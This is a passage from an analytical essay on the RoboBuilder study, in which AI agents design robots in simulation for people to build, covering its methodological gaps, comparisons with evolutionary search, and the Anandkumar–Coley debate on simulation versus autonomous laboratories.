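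In one case, Opus 5.5 designed a robot with spoked wheels that crossed the bumps in simulation, but on the real course its wheels spun against a ridge. Opus 5.5 lowered the simulator's friction coefficient between hard plastic and the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated robot then failed in the same way. It replaced the wheels with slowly turning wheel-legs, and the new robot crossed the real course.

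After one round, 13 of the 18 failures had a working replacement, which raised the success rate at the two easier levels from 73% to 93%. Nehme and colleagues credit the redesigns more than the changes to the simulator, but they didn't test the two separately.

The experiment also had no control group that tried again without seeing the videos. If every failed task had received a second design with the usual 73% chance of working, the success rate would have risen to 1 − 0.27², which is also 93%. A blind second attempt would probably have done worse, since the failed tasks are likely to be harder than average. The result shows that building a second robot helps, but not how much of the gain came from the video. Two inexpensive experiments could test how the videos help: one would tell agents only that the design failed, and the other would give them the video without access to the simulator's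 code.

### What RoboBuilder didn't measure

The group counted a robot as working if it crossed in any of up to three attempts, which could inflate the results, though the effect seems small. At the two easier levels, 68% of single attempts succeeded, compared with 73% of designs. If the outcome had been mostly luck, three attempts at 68% each would have led to about 97% of designs succeeding. Instead, each robot tended to succeed or fail consistently, so most failures came from the design, the build or the course.

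A larger limitation is that each agent did each task only once, and people built each design only once. A bad result may therefore reflect one unlucky search or one careless assembly, and most differences between agents are too small to interpret.

The group also didn't build the most heavily optimised designs. After finding a robot that passed, each agent used up to 50 simulations to make it as light as possible and another 50 to make it as fast as possible. These two tasks took up 11,689 of the study's 16,427 simulations. The 66% rate applies to robots that only had to pass. Because strong optimisation tends to select designs that benefit from simulator errors, the rate for the lightest and fastest robots could be much lower.

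Another task provides a little evidence about designs that the simulator rejects. Each agent designed one robot to cross all ten obstacles at the easiest level, and people tested these four robots on every course, including those where the simulator predicted failure. The robots made 19 of 40 crossings in simulation and 19 in reality, but not all on the same courses. In at least two cases, a robot crossed a real course where the simulator had predicted failure. Those two predictions were marginal, since the simulated robot passed under slightly different conditions. The task was hard, and no robot crossed more than six obstacles. The bumps require a high chassis, for example, while the rope suits a light one that hangs from above.

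### Agents against random and genetic search

The agents did far better than the conventional searches in the study. The table counts tasks passed in simulation.

| Method | Simulations per task | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents | Up to 60 | 86 of 120 |
| Best agent, one answer without a simulator | 0 | 2 of 30 |
| Random search, all parts | 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Genetic algorithm, all parts | 30 | 0 of 30 |
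| Genetic algorithm, adjustable car | Up to 60 | 1 of 30 |
| Random and genetic search, all parts, level 1 only | 300 | 3 of 20 |

The conventional searches built vehicles with wheels or treads. The agents also produced legs, wheel-legs, printed hoops and trolleys that hang from the rope. They drew on general engineering knowledge from their training, and the best agent's first idea led to a pass in 57% of its runs. The result for single answers shows that they still needed the simulator.

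This comparison is good evidence that agents need few simulations, which is the right thing to test when each simulation is slow. It is much weaker evidence about what evolution can do. The genetic algorithm had a population of six, so 30 simulations gave it only five generations, while evolutionary searches often use tens of thousands of runs. Nehme and colleagues also had to turn each robot into a list of 98 numbers for the search to vary, which limited each robot to at most 12 building steps. They accept that their evolutionary search isn't the strongest possible.

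Only 4% of the agents' steps changed the basic concept, while two-thirds adjusted the same machine. On average, a step to a new kind of design raised the best progress so far by three to four times as much as a refinement did. Yet the agents that tried more kinds of design didn't pass more tasks, and Sonnet 5.5, which tried the most, passed the fewest. Choosing new ideas well may therefore matter more than forcing an agent to try many.

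### Can simulation replace most experiments?

RoboBuilder's agents simulated 12,774 different robots, and people built 135. The group estimates that each robot took about 1.8 hours to build and test, so physically testing all of them would have taken about 23,000 hours instead of 240. Simulation replaced about 99% of the physical tests. The remaining 1% were essential because the simulations did not usefully predict success until people had measured the parts and filmed real failures.

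Anandkumar (2026) and Coley (2026), writing in the same issue of *Daedalus*, agree that science has plenty of ideas and that making and testing things is the bottleneck, but they draw different conclusions about where researchers should put their effort. In *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?*, Anandkumar wants AI models of physics that are accurate enough to make most experiments unnecessary. Coley, in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, wants laboratories that can carry out far more experiments.

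Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist at Caltech, argues that language models can't predict which of their ideas will work because they have learned from text. She recommends neural operators, networks that learn to solve the equations of physics at any level of detail. She reports that in many fields they run 10,000 to a million times faster than conventional solvers. They are also differentiable, so they can guide the search for a design. Anandkumar led the team that invented neural operators and is arguing for her own method, but she supports her case with a design that was made into a physical object.

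Bacteria can swim up the inside of a medical catheter into the patient's body, and a neural operator helped to find an internal shape that obstructs them. According to Anandkumar, the new shape reduced contamination a hundredfold and needed only one set of physical experiments. The task suited simulation because physicists understand slow flow through a narrow tube well, and the shape was the main thing to decide. The effect was also so large that a prediction wrong by a factor of three would still have led to a much better catheter.

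Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT, works on molecules, where conditions are less favourable. Chemists may need months or years to make a new molecule, and Coley reports that the top-scoring ones proposed by AI often underperform once made. He calls the gap between proposing a molecule and having a tested substance the "execution gap". As a student, he helped build a robotic system that made drug molecules by following recipes from an AI program, and he says it worked only within narrow limits. Powders stick, liquids clog and instruments give ambiguous readings, as the argument over the A-Lab's materials showed. Predicting more accurately how a molecule binds to a protein would not solve any of these problems.

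The disagreement is largely about why predictions fail. Sometimes scientists know the equations, but solving them takes too long. Anandkumar notes that current methods would need longer than the age of the universe to solve Schrödinger's equation exactly for a molecule with about a hundred electrons. A much faster approximation would help in such cases. In other cases, the information is missing. The equations for the motion of rigid parts don't include the torque at which a particular plastic pin starts to slip, so a faster solver would not have corrected the wrong answers from RoboBuilder's first simulator.

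Anandkumar proposes checking designs against physical laws so that researchers can trust them with little or no prototyping. This check can detect when a network violates a known equation, but not when the equation leaves out an effect, such as the wake of a flapping wing. She also acknowledges that models trained only on data tend to be overconfident outside that data. For instance, some AI weather models fail to forecast storms more extreme than any in their training records.

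Weather forecasting is the best support for her position, but it also shows how much real data the approach needs. Her group's FourCastNet produces forecasts tens of thousands of times faster than physics-based models and, she reports, more accurately. It learned from about 40 years of satellite observations combined with physical modelling, which gave it information that a solver working from equations alone doesn't have. Few other fields have such thorough measurements. Real data also mattered in robotics. *Physical AI* describes a study in which adding simulated training data made robots two to seven times as successful when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the researchers collected more real data too.

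Better simulation and better laboratories also reduce the same cost. If building and testing a design costs c and a share p of the designs work, the average cost of each working design is

c / p.

Doubling the share of designs that work saves as much time as halving the time needed to build and test each one. RoboBuilder's figures allow a rough estimate of how much time calibration saved. Each working robot took about 2.7 hours of building and testing at the calibrated success rate of 66%, but would have taken at least 10 hours at the uncalibrated rate of at most 18%. Calibration required building and testing 26 robots, which took about 27 hours, so it made up for that time after roughly four working robots, not counting computing or the time people spent on bench measurements.

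For a new drug, c may be months of a chemist's time, and the experiments needed to calibrate a simulator are just as slow. Faster laboratories would speed up the testing of candidates and also supply the measurements that improve predictions. Coley imagines a time when ordering an experiment is as convenient as ordering a long simulation. Today's autonomous laboratories are far from that, and he describes them as "fenced-in explorers" that can test only what their equipment allows. When the parts and forces are familiar, simulation can already replace most of the tests between a first idea and a finished design. For a new kind of molecule or machine, the early experiments are the hardest to replace, because the simulator can't be trusted without them.
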